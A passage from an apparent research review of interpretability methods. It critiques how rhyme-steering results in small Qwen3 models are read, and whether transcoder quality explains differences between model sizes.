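| Rhyme | Increase in 0.6B | Increase in 1.7B | Highest probability in 0.6B | Highest probability in 1.7B |
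|---|---|---|---|---|
| -teen | 157-fold | 16.4-fold | $4.5 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| -ation | 5.4-fold | 3.8-fold | $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$ | $8.2 \times 10^{-7}$ |

The result shows that a larger model in the same family does not always respond more strongly to this kind of steering. It provides almost no evidence about planning, because the effects occurred at or next to the final token.

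The difference is also small. Much of the tenfold gap for "-teen" arises because the word started out less likely in the 0.6B model. The highest probabilities differ by a factor of only about two, and each rhyme was tested with one prompt. Changing the injected feature can alter the result by four orders of magnitude, so a factor of two could easily come from the choice of feature. The 1.7B model's vector is also twice as long, so its CLT is only half as wide relative to the vector.

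Jacopin also treats CLT quality as a plausible explanation and does not claim to contradict Hanna and Ameisen. The trend Hanna and Ameisen found is mainly a difference between the small models and the 14B model. On the article task, the 0.6B and 1.7B models both had zero recall of "an", so the evidence for the trend did not include a difference between those two.

### Checking the tools at each size

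A study that compares model sizes can at least measure how well its transcoders work in each model. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) does this for Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B, after finding that a type of circuit was missing from the smallest. The 0.6B replacement model predicted the same next token as the original in 98.7% of cases, and the paper concludes that poor transcoders cannot explain the missing circuit.

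The check is useful, but the conclusion is too strong. Agreement depends heavily on the prompts. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports only about 50% agreement for CLTs on varied text. A replacement model can also predict the same token as the original model through different steps. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's experiments, a simplified set of neurons with a small trained correction predicted the original model's output better than transcoders did, even though it reproduced the MLPs' outputs less accurately.

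The most direct test of the tools would keep the model fixed and change only the transcoder. Anthropic could repeat the rhyme experiments on Haiku with CLTs as narrow as the open ones, or with PLTs. If the features for "rabbit" still appeared at the line break, the case for a real difference between the models would be much stronger. If they disappeared, their absence in a small open model would be very weak evidence of such a difference.
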